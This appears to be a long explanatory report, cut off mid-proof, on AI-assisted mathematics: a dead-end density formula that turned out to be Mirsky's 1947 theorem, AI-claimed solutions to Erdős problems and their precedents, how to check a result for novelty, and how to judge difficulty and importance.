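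Each C(S) is an Euler product, an infinite product with one factor for each prime:

```
C(S) = Π (over all primes p) (1 − νₚ(S)/p²)
```

Here νₚ(S) is the number of remainders of N modulo p² for which p² divides N or 10N + d for some d in S. The share of numbers that avoid these remainders is 1 − νₚ(S)/p². By the Chinese remainder theorem, the remainders for different primes are independent, so these shares multiply.

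The Chinese remainder theorem handles only finitely many primes at a time, so Chen and colleagues apply it to the primes up to a cutoff z and bound the effect of the rest. The squares of primes above z rule out at most a constant times X/z + √X of the numbers up to X. As a fraction of X, this bound tends to zero if z grows slowly with X.

The counts νₚ(S) come from short calculations:

- For p ≥ 7, νₚ(S) is 1 plus the number of nonzero digits in S.
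- For p = 3, it is 1 plus the number of digits in S from 1 to 8, because 0 and 9 are both bad only when 9 divides N.
- For p = 5, it is 1 if S contains neither 0 nor 5, 5 if it contains only 0 of the two, 6 if it contains only 5, and 10 if it contains both.
- For p = 2, it is 1 if S has no even digits, 2 if its even digits all come from {0, 4, 8}, 3 if they all come from {2, 6}, and 4 if it has digits from both groups.

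In the last case the factor for p = 2 is 1 − 4/4 = 0, since one of the numbers is a multiple of 4 whether N is even or odd. This removes 672 of the 1,024 terms. The remaining sets contain at most seven nonzero digits, so the whole calculation requires only eight different products over the primes from 7 upward.

### Base 2 by hand

The same formula works in any base b, with bN + d in place of 10N + d. In base 2 the only digits are 0 and 1, so there are just four sets:

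| Set S | Numbers that must be square-free | C(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | N | 6/π² ≈ 0.60793 |
| {0} | N, 2N | 4/π² ≈ 0.40528 |
| {1} | N, 2N + 1 | 0.48395 |
| {0, 1} | N, 2N, 2N + 1 | 0.32263 |

In the second row, N has to be odd, and the density of odd square-free numbers is 4/π². For the other two rows, every odd prime p has two bad remainders modulo p², one for N and one for 2N + 1, so it contributes a factor of 1 − 2/p². The prime 2 contributes 3/4 if S = {1}, because N only has to avoid multiples of 4, and 1/2 if S = {0, 1}, because N has to be odd. Since 1 − 2/p² is also 1/2 for p = 2, the value in the last row is the product of 1 − 2/p² over all primes, about 0.32263. The value for {1} is one and a half times as large.

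The alternating sum is 0.60793 − 0.40528 − 0.48395 + 0.32263 = 0.04133, which agrees with the 4.13253 × 10⁻² in Chen and colleagues' paper. The smallest dead end in base 2 is 22, since 44 is a multiple of 4 and 45 is a multiple of 9.

The random model is much closer to the truth in small bases:

| Base | Random model | True density | Model divided by truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.3 × 10⁻² | 4.1 × 10⁻² | 2.3 |
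| 3 | 3.7 × 10⁻² | 9.4 × 10⁻³ | 3.9 |
| 5 | 5.6 × 10⁻³ | 8.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 69 |
| 7 | 8.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 280 |
| 10 | 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 40,000 |

### What AxiomProver contributed

AxiomProver received the formula for Fel's conjecture and had to prove it, but for dead ends it had to find the formula too. The input file contained the definition of a dead end in base b and instructions to find the constant, with proof, but not the answer. AxiomProver found the alternating sum of Euler products, wrote it into `problem.lean` and proved it for every base in `solution.lean`.

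The formula is a real answer because anyone can use it to calculate a number. If AxiomProver had defined the constant as "the limit of the share of dead ends up to X", it would only have had to prove that the limit exists.

### Mirsky's theorem of 1947

Chen and colleagues dated the preprint 3 February 2026, and on 6 February their repository still presented the result without correction. Kannan Soundararajan, a number theorist at Stanford, then told them that Leon Mirsky had obtained the result in 1947. Chen and colleagues added this to the repository and to a second version of the paper. They said that they had relied on the 2024 paper by Miller and colleagues, which doesn't cite Mirsky, and that they would not submit the manuscript to a journal.

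Two years after the original theorem, Mirsky summarised it in *On the frequency of pairs of square-free numbers with a given difference*. For any fixed, distinct whole numbers k₁, …, kₛ, the number of n up to x for which n + k₁, …, n + kₛ are all square-free is a constant times x, with an error of roughly x^(2/3). The constant is a product over the primes. The theorem also covers cubes and higher powers in place of squares, and it sharpened a 1936 estimate by S. S. Pillai.

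A dead end involves N and 10N + d, which is only a slightly different form. For every prime p other than 2 and 5, p² divides N exactly when it divides 10N, so one can put n = 10N and use Mirsky's factor, in which νₚ is the number of different remainders that 0 and the digits in S leave on division by p². Only the factors for 2 and 5 need a separate calculation. Mirsky also mentioned in his 1949 note that his method extends to pairs of the form q₁n + k₁ and q₂n + k₂. An expert would regard the dead-end formula as an application of Mirsky's work, and Chen and colleagues accepted this.

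Mirsky's error term is also much smaller. Chen and colleagues prove that the error is at most a constant times X/√(log X). Ignoring constants, that is about 190 billion at X = 10¹², whereas X^(2/3) is 100 million.

Mathematicians had not forgotten the theorem, either. In *Ergodic Properties of Square-Free Numbers*, Cellarosi and Sinai (2011) give Mirsky's product formula and call the subject classical. The paper also contains the two less familiar constants in the base 2 calculation, 4/π² and 0.32263.

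### What the correction changes

The correction removes the claim that AxiomProver had solved an open problem. The Lean proof is as valid as it was before Soundararajan's message, and AxiomProver still deserves credit for getting from an ordinary-language question to a correct formula and a complete formal proof. But this is weaker evidence of original thinking than it first seemed, because the formula had been in print for decades. Without knowing the training data, outsiders can't tell whether AxiomProver had in effect seen it.

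The comparison with the random model may well be new. Mirsky wasn't writing about digit walks, and somebody had to notice how much the independence assumption overestimates dead ends. But the comparison concerns a model from 2024 and needs only the old theorem and some arithmetic.

The paper left the conjecture about infinite walks open. A walk stops immediately at a dead end, but it can also be certain to stop later, when every possible continuation reaches a dead end after more digits. The rarity of dead ends among all numbers doesn't rule this out, because dead ends could still be common among the numbers that a walk can reach from a one-digit start, whose share of all numbers shrinks to zero. Miller and colleagues counted 405,938 reachable numbers with seven digits (4.5% of all seven-digit numbers) and 2,568,499 with eight (2.9%). The counts still favour the conjecture, since there are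 about 6.3 times as many reachable numbers with each added digit.

Later work has settled the question for some other sequences. *On digit-appending walks along linear recurrences* (2026) gives a condition that rules out infinite walks with a bounded number of digits appended per step. Square-free numbers are far more plentiful than the terms of such sequences, so the method doesn't apply to them.

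### How to check for novelty

No search can prove that a result is new, but a systematic one would probably have found Mirsky.

1. Find out who called the problem open, and what exactly they asked. Miller and colleagues conjectured that an infinite walk exists. They didn't ask for the density of dead ends, so no source had called that question open. A question that nobody seems to have asked may simply be an old question in new words. Even an explicit label can be out of date, as several Erdős problems have shown.

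2. Restate the problem without its recent vocabulary. Searching for "dead ends" and "digit walks" leads to a handful of new papers. "Several linear expressions that are square-free at the same time" leads to a literature that goes back to Pillai and Mirsky.

3. Search for the answer and for simple special cases. The base 2 calculation needs the product of 1 − 2/p². OEIS's *Decimal expansion of Feller-Tornier constant*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of number sequences, lists its digits. A comment from 2011 identifies it as the density of square-free n for which n + 1 is also square-free, which is the simplest case of Mirsky's theorem.

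4. Consider the age of the methods. AxiomProver's result follows from inclusion–exclusion, the Chinese remainder theorem and the fact that the sum of 1/p² converges. Mathematicians had all of these long before 1947. If a natural question has a short answer by old methods, somebody may well have found it already.

5. Ask a specialist in the underlying objects. Chen and colleagues thank Miller and Scott Kominers, who have both written about digit walks, for comments on an earlier version. But it was Soundararajan, an expert on the distribution of primes and related numbers, who recognised the theorem. Soundararajan was not hard to find either, as a co-author of one of the 12 works that Miller and colleagues cite.

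6. Compare the statements in detail. The older theorem may cover only part of the new one, or it may be stronger, as Mirsky's error term is. Small differences in form matter less than whether an expert could bridge them in an afternoon.

7. Search again just before publication. Cellarosi knew Mirsky's work well but wrote the first version of the 2026 paper without knowing of a recent preprint by Jiang on the one-dimensional case. The next version sets out which of Jiang's estimates it improves and by how much, so a reader can see what is still new.

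Language models can do much of the searching, but a person still has to read what they find. Axiom's *Attacking Hard Open Problems* recommends ordinary language models for literature searches and describes the company's prover as a tool for proofs.

Lean can't do any of these steps, because its kernel doesn't check when a theorem was first proved. The kernel would have accepted AxiomProver's proof even if Mirsky's theorem had been in Mathlib.

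## Separating new proofs from old ones among the Erdős problems

Mirsky's theorem was easy to miss because its statement doesn't involve digit walks. Earlier proofs of Erdős problems can also be missed, because the public database that marks each problem as open or solved depends on what its curator knows. Between October 2025 and February 2026, AI users repeatedly announced solutions to problems listed as open, then found that the answers had already been published.

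### What "open" means in the database

Thomas Bloom began the collection in early 2023 as a personal list of a couple of hundred problems, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) recounts. He was struggling to remember which ones already had answers and which ones mathematicians had simply stopped thinking about. Erdős scattered questions through more than 1,500 papers and through letters, sometimes in vague or inconsistent wording, so Bloom had to decide which version of a question made the most sense. By January 2026 the database held 1,179 problems, with 483 marked as solved.

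According to The Decoder, Bloom has explained that labeling a problem "open" means only that he personally doesn't know of a solution. Feng and colleagues quote a similar rule of thumb, under which "open" roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one.

An entry can therefore mislead in two ways. The literature may already contain the answer, perhaps in a paper that never mentions Erdős. The wording may also differ from the question Erdős meant to ask, so that a correct answer to the entry leaves his question open.

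Old solutions to Erdős problems were turning up well before AI was involved. From the start of 2024 to August 2025, Bloom changed 111 problems from open to solved, some of them because a proof that was already years old was rediscovered or verified.

### October 2025: ten references announced as ten solutions

The mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney was using ChatGPT to check the literature when it returned a reference that settled an Erdős problem thought to be open. Sawhney then contacted Mark Sellke, who was on leave from a university to work at OpenAI. They prompted ChatGPT to look for more, and Scientific American reports that it found lost solutions to nine other problems.

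Sellke announced the finds carefully, writing that the problems were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems (eWeek, *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*). He later deleted the post. Bloom replied that it was "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had found references rather than proofs (Fortune, 2025).

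Weil had credited the model with other people's work, but OpenAI's own paper from the following month, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), describes the results correctly. Sawhney and Sellke's chapter lists problems 223, 339, 494, 515, 621, 822, 883, 903, 1043 and 1079 under previously published solutions, and for problem 883 it counts only one of two parts. Finding these solutions was useful because mathematicians had wasted effort on problems whose answers were already known.

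### Aletheia's sweep of 700 problems

The most informative study of the database came from DeepMind. Between 2 and 9 December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on all 700 problems that Bloom then listed as open. For 212 of them, Aletheia returned an answer that its own verifier marked as potentially correct.

The first human readers, most of whom weren't experts in the relevant fields, then cut the list to 27 candidates. The team accepted some mistakes at this stage to save time. A smaller group of specialists read those candidates carefully and consulted outsiders when a proof was right but its novelty was unclear.

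| Outcome | Problems | Share of the 200 graded answers | Share of all 700 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer that passed the verifier | 488 | – | 69.7% |
| Answer too ambiguous to grade | 12 | – | 1.7% |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% | 19.6% |
| Valid only under an unintended reading | 50 | 25.0% | 7.1% |
| Correct, but the literature already had a solution | 9 | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| Correct and apparently new | 4 | 2.0% | 0.6% |

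These figures come from the revision of 5 February 2026. The version posted a week earlier listed five new solutions and eight found in the literature, and at one point the team had counted as many as nine new ones. Feng and colleagues attribute the decreases to trouble with the literature, not to errors in the mathematics. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, a survey from November 2026, still credits Aletheia with four new solutions.

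Checking the proofs took a smaller share of the work than the team had expected. The longest and hardest step was finding out whether a correct solution was already in print and whether it answered the intended question.

### Valid answers to the wrong question

Aletheia gave 50 answers that were technically valid but did not address the problem as intended, and 13 that did. Many of the 50 were trivial. The main cause was that Aletheia often chose a different standard meaning of a technical term, because it had not received the explanation of conventions on Bloom's site. "Convolution", for example, can refer to two different ways of combining sequences.

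In other cases the entry itself was at fault. The most instructive one is problem 75, which concerns infinite graphs. A graph is a set of nodes, some of which are joined by links, and its chromatic number is the smallest number of colours that allows every two linked nodes to have different colours. A stronger form of the problem asks for a graph that meets two demands:

- It needs ℵ₁ colours, where ℵ₁ is the smallest uncountable infinity.
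- Any n of its nodes include a fixed share of n with no links among them.

The first condition requires many links, and the second limits their number in every finite part of the graph. Another internal DeepMind model constructed a graph that meets both. Its nodes are the pairs (x, y) from a very large ordered set with x before y, and each (x, y) is linked to every (y, z).

To find unlinked nodes among any n of these, we toss a coin for each element of the ordered set and put the element in group A if the coin lands heads. Of the n pairs, we keep each (x, y) with x in A and y outside it. No two kept pairs are linked, because the element they share would have to be both in A and outside it. Each pair has a 1 in 4 chance of being kept, so the average number kept is n/4, and some outcome of the tosses keeps at least that many.

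The argument about the number of colours had a gap, which Feng and colleagues repaired by assuming the continuum hypothesis, a standard extra axiom about infinite sets. But the result still didn't answer Erdős's question, because the graph has more than the ℵ₁ nodes he allowed. Bloom had copied the problem accurately from a 1995 paper in which Erdős left out the limit on nodes. Erdős had stated the problem correctly elsewhere, including in a 1982 paper with András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi, which also contains essentially the same proof as the model's.

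A Lean version of the database entry would have omitted the condition too, so a formal proof would not have exposed the mistake.

### The nine old solutions

Feng and colleagues divide the nine literature finds by how Aletheia reached them. For problems 333, 591, 705, 992 and 1105, Aletheia cited a published solution. For problems 397, 659, 935 and 1089, it wrote its own argument, and people later found that the result was already known.

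Problem 397 is the easiest to check. Erdős and Ronald Graham asked whether only finitely many equations exist in which a product of numbers of the form binom(2m, m) equals another such product, with every m different. Aletheia found an endless family. The first member is

```
binom(6,3) · binom(8,4) · binom(100,50) = binom(4,2) · binom(12,6) · binom(98,49)
```

The two large numbers nearly cancel, since binom(100,50) is exactly 3.96 times binom(98,49). This leaves 20 × 70 × 3.96 = 5,544 on the left and 6 × 924 = 5,544 on the right. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle independently produced the same counterexample. The question then turned out to be essentially one that China had used in 2012 to select its International Mathematical Olympiad team, and that somebody on a forum for contest problems had called "too easy".

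Problem 1089 is about how many points one can place in high-dimensional space before they must have at least a given number of different distances between them. Eiichi and Etsuko Bannai answered it in a remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without knowing that Erdős had asked. Aletheia's reasoning log shows no sign that the model opened that paper but mentions its sequel many times. Feng and colleagues consider this a likely case of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training data without credit. They could search the logs for direct copying but couldn't tell from them what the model had absorbed in training.

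### The four new solutions

The four apparently new solutions settle all of Problems 652 and 1051, and one part each of Problems 654 and 1040.

The answer to Problem 652 follows directly from a published theorem about points and curves. Aletheia cited the wrong paper for this theorem and gave the wrong exponents, but the conclusion still holds with the correct ones. The table therefore counts solutions that need small repairs as "correct".

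Problem 654 is whether any n points in the plane, no four of them on a circle, must include one with nearly n different distances to the others. Aletheia showed that the answer is no by placing half the points on the vertical axis, at plus or minus a power of 3, and half on the horizontal axis, at plus or minus a power of 2.

A point on the vertical axis is equally far from 2ʲ and −2ʲ on the horizontal axis, so the n/2 points there give only n/4 distances. The other points on the vertical axis add fewer than n/2, so the total is below 3n/4. A circle through four of the points would have to pass through two on each axis. By a theorem of school geometry, a power of 3 would then equal a power of 2, which is impossible here.

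This fully answers the question as the database worded it. But elsewhere Erdős had asked a version in which no three points lie on a line, which rules out the example. Aletheia tried that version too and got it wrong, so Feng and colleagues list the solution as partial.

### Problem 1051 step by step

Erdős and Graham asked in 1980 about sums of the form

```
1/(a₁a₂) + 1/(a₂a₃) + 1/(a₃a₄) + ⋯
```

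where a₁, a₂, a₃, … are increasing whole numbers. If they grow extremely fast, must the sum be irrational, meaning that it is not a fraction of whole numbers? "Extremely fast" means that for some fixed c above 1, aₙ is eventually larger than c^(2ⁿ), so the exponent doubles at each step.

Some condition on growth is necessary, because with aₙ = n the sum is 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + ⋯ = 1, which is rational. With aₙ = 2^(2ⁿ), or 4, 16, 256 and so on, the sum is 1/2⁶ + 1/2¹² + 1/2²⁴ + ⋯. Its binary digits are all zeros except for ones at positions 6, 12, 24, 48 and so on. The gaps keep widening, so the digits never settle into a repeating cycle and the sum is irrational.

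Aletheia proved that the answer is yes in general. Suppose the sum were a fraction p/q. Dropping some terms from the start doesn't change whether a sum is rational, so one can assume every aₙ is at least 2. Let Pₙ be the product a₁a₂⋯aₙ, and let Rₙ be the sum from the term 1/(aₙaₙ₊₁) onward.

1. **The rest of the sum can't be too small.** Rₙ is p/q minus the first n − 1 terms, whose denominators all divide Pₙ. Hence q·Pₙ·Rₙ is a whole number. It is positive, so it is at least 1, and Rₙ ≥ 1/(q·Pₙ).

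2. **The sequence can't grow too fast.** Because the aₙ are increasing whole numbers, each term 1/(aₖaₖ₊₁) is at most 1/aₖ − 1/aₖ₊₁. Adding these differences from k = n + 1 onward gives Rₙ₊₁ ≤ 1/aₙ₊₁. So Rₙ is at most 1/(aₙaₙ₊₁) + 1/aₙ₊₁. Comparing this with step 1 shows that aₙ₊₁ is at most 1.5·q·Pₙ, and therefore Pₙ₊₁ ≤ C·Pₙ² with C = 1.5·q.

3. **The growth settles down.** By step 2, moving from n to n + 1 can raise the 2ⁿ-th root of Pₙ by a factor of at most C^(1/2ⁿ⁺¹). These factors approach 1 so quickly that the root converges to a limit. Since aₙ = Pₙ/Pₙ₋₁, the 2ⁿ-th root of aₙ converges as well. Call its limit L. The limit for Pₙ is then L², and the growth condition makes L greater than 1.

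4. **The two bounds conflict.** For large n, aₙ is roughly L^(2ⁿ) and aₙ₊₁ is roughly L^(2·2ⁿ). The first term of Rₙ is therefore about 1/L^(3·2ⁿ), and the later terms are much smaller. But step 1 requires Rₙ to be at least about 1/L^(2·2ⁿ), because Pₙ is about L^(2·2ⁿ). Since L is greater than 1, this is impossible for large n. ∎

Aletheia's full proof replaces "roughly" in step 4 with exact inequalities, using numbers slightly below L.

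A good test of such a proof is to try it on a similar statement that is false, such as the same claim for sums of 1/aₙ, without the neighbouring factor. In the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/43 + ⋯, each denominator is one more than the product of all the earlier ones. These denominators grow just as fast, but the sum is exactly 1. With single factors, the two exponents in step 4 are equal, so the argument correctly produces no contradiction.

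Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's original answer to 1051, which differs from the one above. Four accepted it, but the fifth objected to a key deduction that Aletheia had justified only by "standard comparison theorems". Further debate didn't settle the matter, so Feng and colleagues printed a proof from another run and released both outputs.

Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate who contributed to the study, later formalised the solution in Lean. Mathematicians also worked with Aletheia and Deep Think on a paper that generalises the solution. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that formalised that paper in 8,513 lines of Lean, with 111 lemmas and theorems.

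### Barreto, Price and GPT-5.2 Pro

While DeepMind was still checking its results, Barreto and a friend, Liam Price, were giving batches of Erdős problems to OpenAI's public models. They noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make the problems seem easier. Price then gave each answer to a fresh copy of the chatbot and asked it to find mistakes.

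Their first apparent success was problem 333. Early on Christmas morning, Barreto posted a proof and described it as the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved fully autonomously. Within hours another user pointed to the answer in a 1977 paper by Erdős and Donald Newman, written three years before Erdős published the question. DeepMind's team had recognised the mistake because Aletheia had cited that paper in its then-unpublished sweep. Barreto acknowledged the error and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

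Problem 728 went better. It asks how large k = a + b − n can be when a!·b! divides n!·k!, where a, b and n are whole numbers and a! means 1 × 2 × ⋯ × a. For example, 7!·5! divides 10!·2!, with k = 2. The entry was vague, and if a and b are allowed to be very large, there are easy solutions with huge k.

On 4 January 2026 Barreto posted a Lean proof that Aristotle had built from an argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. Participants in the site's forum discussed what Erdős had probably meant and decided the proof was only a partial result. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether it could extend its argument to the version they had settled on. The model did so, and Aristotle completed the formal proof on 6 January.

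KoishiChan, a forum participant who had found earlier solutions to several other "AI-solved" problems, searched the literature for an earlier solution to this one and found none. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* still classifies the problem as previously open.

### How the proof of problem 728 works

The final theorem requires a and b to lie between εn and (1 − ε)n for a fixed small ε, which rules out the easy solutions. It shows that, for any two chosen multiples of log n, infinitely many examples have k between them.

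The proof sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k. The original condition then becomes

```
binom(m + k, k) divides binom(2m, m)
```

When k = 2, this is true for m = 5, since 21 divides 252, but false for m = 4, since 15 doesn't divide 70.

Kummer's theorem, a classical result, explains the difference. The number of times a prime p divides binom(2m, m) equals the number of carries in the base-p sum m + m. In base 3, the number 4 is written 11, and 11 + 11 = 22 has no carries, so 3 doesn't divide binom(8, 4) = 70. The number 5 is written 12, and 12 + 12 has two carries, so 9 divides binom(10, 5) = 252.

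The task is therefore to find an m with many carries in every prime base at once. A digit of at least half the base always causes a carry, and in any prime base at least a third of the possible digits are that large, so a typical large m has many carries. The only danger is that one of the numbers m + 1, …, m + k is divisible by an unusually high power of some prime, which would require too many carries, but this is rare.

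The proof counts the numbers between M and 2M that have too few carries or contain such a high power for some prime up to 2k. For large M, these numbers don't fill the interval, so at least one suitable m is left. The count can leave out primes above 2k because they always produce enough carries.

The idea of treating digits as if they were random was not new. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* compares the argument with a 2015 paper by the number theorist Carl Pomerance, which uses the same theorem of Kummer in a similar way. Forum participants wrote to Pomerance, who replied on 11 January that the older method should give a similar result. Pomerance then wrote a note showing that it does, with slightly stronger bounds.

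AI also solved problem 729 on 10 January and problem 401 on 11 January. Both follow from modified versions of the same argument, and Sothanaphan, who wrote up the proof of 728, derives all three results from one general theorem. Mathematically, the three are close to a single result, although they count separately in a tally of solved problems.

### What Aristotle contributed

In this work, GPT-5.2 Pro found the ideas and Aristotle wrote them in Lean. For problem 728, Aristotle could take Kummer's theorem from Mathlib. The file also contains a proof of a Chernoff bound, the standard estimate that limits how often a random number has far fewer large digits than average. Boris Alexeev, another forum participant, later ran Aristotle on its own proof to simplify it.

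A formaliser can also change the mathematics. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes a proof, drafted by ChatGPT, that relied on a certain map never sending two inputs to the same output. After Aristotle had finished the Lean version, the human authors noticed that the map in the draft did send different inputs to the same output, and they couldn't understand how the formal proof had succeeded. They translated the Lean code back into ordinary language and found that Aristotle had replaced the map with one that worked.

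A prose proof may be wrong even when the kernel accepts the Lean proof it inspired, so anyone who publishes both has to check that they match.

Aristotle can also sometimes detect false statements. In Harmonic's *Aristotle* (2025), the system found counterexamples to four exercises in a textbook by Terence Tao. The first version of Problem 728 was true but differed from what Erdős had probably meant, so people in the forum had to notice the difference.

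Aristotle also has limits on long arguments. LeanMarathon's developers gave it two research papers on Erdős problems, including the one that generalises Problem 1051, and it failed on both after tens of hours.

### Which of these solutions had precedents

Feng and colleagues surveyed the other AI solutions announced by early February. The account of OpenAI's models below draws on their notes and the history of problem 728.

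| Problem | Source of the solution | What people found in earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| 333 | GPT-5.2 Pro | A 1977 paper by Erdős and Newman had the answer |
| 397 | GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle | Almost the same question appeared in a 2012 Chinese contest |
| 281 | GPT-5.2 Pro | The literature had a solution by a different argument |
| 205 | GPT-5.2 Pro | A forum user, Wouter van Doorn, had posted a similar heuristic argument |
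| 728, 729, 401 | GPT-5.2 Pro, with Aristotle for 728 | No earlier solution, but Pomerance had used closely related methods |
| 652 | GPT-5.2 Pro | The answer follows from a theorem published in 2021 |

Three of these eight problems already had a solution. For the other five, people found much of the method but no complete solution. Barreto, who was partly responsible for the results on 205, 401, 728 and 729, stresses that all four arguments closely follow earlier human ones.

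Treating both kinds of precedent alike would be unfair. Mathematicians often solve problems by adapting a known method, and the result can still be new. A 2025 solution to Problem 333 adds nothing to what Erdős and Newman proved in 1977, whereas the proof of Problem 728 settled a question that nobody had explicitly answered.

### The totals then and now

Tao and others kept a public record of AI contributions to the database. In early 2026 it showed that AI tools had helped change the status of about 100 problems to solved since October. Scientific American noted that most of the help was literature search.

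The record is no longer updated, and its latest data are from 30 June 2026. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, counts the problems in each of its main categories:

| Type of contribution | Problems |
|---|---|
| AI result with little human input, no comparable literature found | 57 |
| AI result with little human input, comparable literature found afterwards | 24 |
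| AI result with little human input, building on literature known beforehand | 37 |
| Substantial collaboration between people and AI | 116 |
| Literature search | 77 |
| Formalisation of a proof or result | 184 |

The first two rows are the most useful here because they cover problems for which nobody knew of comparable work when the AI produced its result. Somebody later found such work for roughly three in ten of them. The proportion was higher in Aletheia's sweep, where four of the eight problems for which it produced a sound argument of its own turned out to have known answers.

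Adding up the rows doesn't give the number of solved problems, because the same problem can appear in several rows and the record includes partial, incorrect and unverified results alongside complete ones. An entry can also move when somebody finds an older paper.

By Bloom's own count, the database had 565 solved problems and 652 open ones in August 2026, up from 483 solved in January. For a benchmark developed with Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, Bloom selected 68 problems that were still open in August and seemed especially interesting and difficult. By 29 October, Epoch AI (2026) listed 17 of them as solved, whether by people or by AI.

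### Why the failures matter

Readers can't tell from a list of successes what to expect from the next answer, because four solved problems could come from ten attempts or ten thousand. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call announced solutions of this kind "a numerator without a denominator".

Judging by the 200 graded answers from Aletheia's sweep, a new Aletheia answer to an "open" Erdős problem in December 2025, already approved by its verifier, had about a one in three chance of being mathematically valid. It had about a one in fifteen chance of also answering the intended question, and a one in fifty chance of being new as well. Without the failures, a reader would have seen only four good proofs and might have trusted the next answer.

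To obtain four new results, people had to sort through 212 answers, diagnose dozens of misreadings and search the literature for every serious candidate. Feng and colleagues published these numbers on Tao's advice. They point out that claims about AI speeding up science usually count the time saved by successes and leave out the time people spend checking wrong answers, fixing subtle errors and looking for uncredited sources.

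The rates apply to one version of Aletheia on one set of problems, and DeepMind has since improved the system. The team didn't have time to grade the answers that the verifier rejected, so nobody knows how many good proofs were among them. The count of four new solutions is an upper bound, since somebody may yet find an older proof.

DeepMind's second sweep, in May 2026, used Lean to avoid false proofs, the largest category of failure in the first sweep. Its agent resolved 9 of 353 formal statements, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. But resolving a formal statement did not always resolve the intended problem. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine statements belong to only seven problems, and they consider four of those unambiguously resolved. Whether a fifth is resolved depends on how one interprets the word "density". For the other two, the agent proved some of the parts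 or a variant, and the main problem is still open.

A fixed test is more informative because the problems and budget are set before anyone knows the results. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each of their 68 problems, with a limit of $300 per attempt, and required a Lean proof. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four solved none. These scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, since a model can find a correct argument but reach the spending limit while formalising it. They are still a better guide to what one attempt is likely to achieve than the 17 problems solved since August in an unknown number of attempts.

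## Judging how hard and how important a result is

Difficulty and importance need separate evidence, but announcements often present evidence of one as evidence of the other. A correct and new proof may have been easy to find, and a hard one may settle a question that few mathematicians care about.

### What counts as evidence

Failed attempts are the best evidence that a problem is hard, especially if specialists made them over many years and published how far they got. A problem's age is much weaker evidence, because an old question may have had few readers. Calling a problem a "conjecture" doesn't show much about its difficulty either. As Chen, Ono and Zhang (2026) explain, the ten conjectures on which Axiom later tested its system all came from one recent paper by four mathematicians, so other people had had little time to try them.

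The methods in the finished proof also help a reader judge how hard the problem was. If a proof combines well-known tools in a familiar way, the problem probably needed an expert's time more than a new idea. But many proofs look obvious once written down, so a reader can easily underestimate the difficulty.

A result's importance depends mainly on what it lets mathematicians prove that they couldn't prove before. Citations are a rough measure of this, and they count most when they come from people with no connection to the developer or to the person who posed the problem.

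The Chen–Gendron conjecture rates much higher for importance than for difficulty. Chen and Gendron called it "an amusing conjecture in number theory" in their abstract, but their formulas for spin parity depended on it, so a proof had an immediate use. Their failure to prove it is only modest evidence of difficulty, because they are geometers and the question belongs to number theory.

### Bernoulli numbers and regular primes

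The theorem on partially regular primes has famous relatives, which makes it easy to overrate. It concerns the Bernoulli numbers Bₙ, which are the coefficients in

```
t/(eᵗ − 1) = B₀ + B₁t + B₂t²/2! + B₃t³/3! + …
```

This function was also the correction factor in the proof of Fel's conjecture. After B₁, every Bernoulli number with an odd index is zero. The others start small and later grow very fast:

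| Index | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1/6 | −1/30 | 1/42 | −1/30 | 5/66 | −691/2730 | 7/6 | −3617/510 | 43867/798 | −174611/330 |

Ernst Kummer connected these fractions with Fermat's Last Theorem in the nineteenth century. The theorem states that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is larger than 2. For a prime exponent p, the left side factors in a larger number system, but numbers in that system may not factor uniquely into primes. A finite group, the class group, measures how badly uniqueness fails. Kummer proved Fermat's claim for every odd prime exponent p that doesn't divide the size of this group. Such primes are called regular, and Kummer showed that p is regular exactly when it divides none of the numerators of B₂, B₄, B₆, …, Bₚ₋₃.

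The smallest irregular prime is 37, which divides the numerator of B₃₂. According to MathWorld, 60.59% of the odd primes below four million are regular, close to the conjectured share of e^(−1/2), or 60.65%. The conjecture comes from a simple model in which p divides each numerator with probability 1/p. There are about p/2 numerators to test, so the probability that p divides none of them is roughly (1 − 1/p)^(p/2), which is close to e^(−1/2) for large p. Jensen proved in 1915 that infinitely many primes are irregular, but according to MathWorld, it is still unproved that infinitely many are regular.

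Partial regularity uses the same test and stops much earlier. Fix a number α above 1/2, and let

```
M(p) = √p / (log p)^α
```

where log is the natural logarithm. A prime p is partially regular if it divides none of the numerators with an even index from 2 up to M(p). Take α just above 1/2. For p = 691 the test ends at B₁₀, so 691 passes even though it divides the numerator of B₁₂. For p = 3617 it continues to B₂₀, so 3617 fails because of B₁₆.

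### The counting proof

AxiomProver proved that at most C·X/(log X)^(2α) primes up to X fail this test, where C is a constant that may depend on α. The proof multiplies all the relevant numerators and shows that the product is too small to have many prime factors.

1. **Collect the failures in one number.** Let m = M(X). Apart from a few small primes, M(p) grows with p, so a prime up to X that fails must divide one of the numerators of B₂, B₄, … up to index m. It therefore divides their product, P. The number of failures is at most the number of different primes that divide P, plus a constant.

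2. **Bound the size of the product.** Euler's formula gives the size of each Bernoulli number:

   ```
   |B₂ₖ| = 2 · (2k)! · ζ(2k) / (2π)²ᵏ
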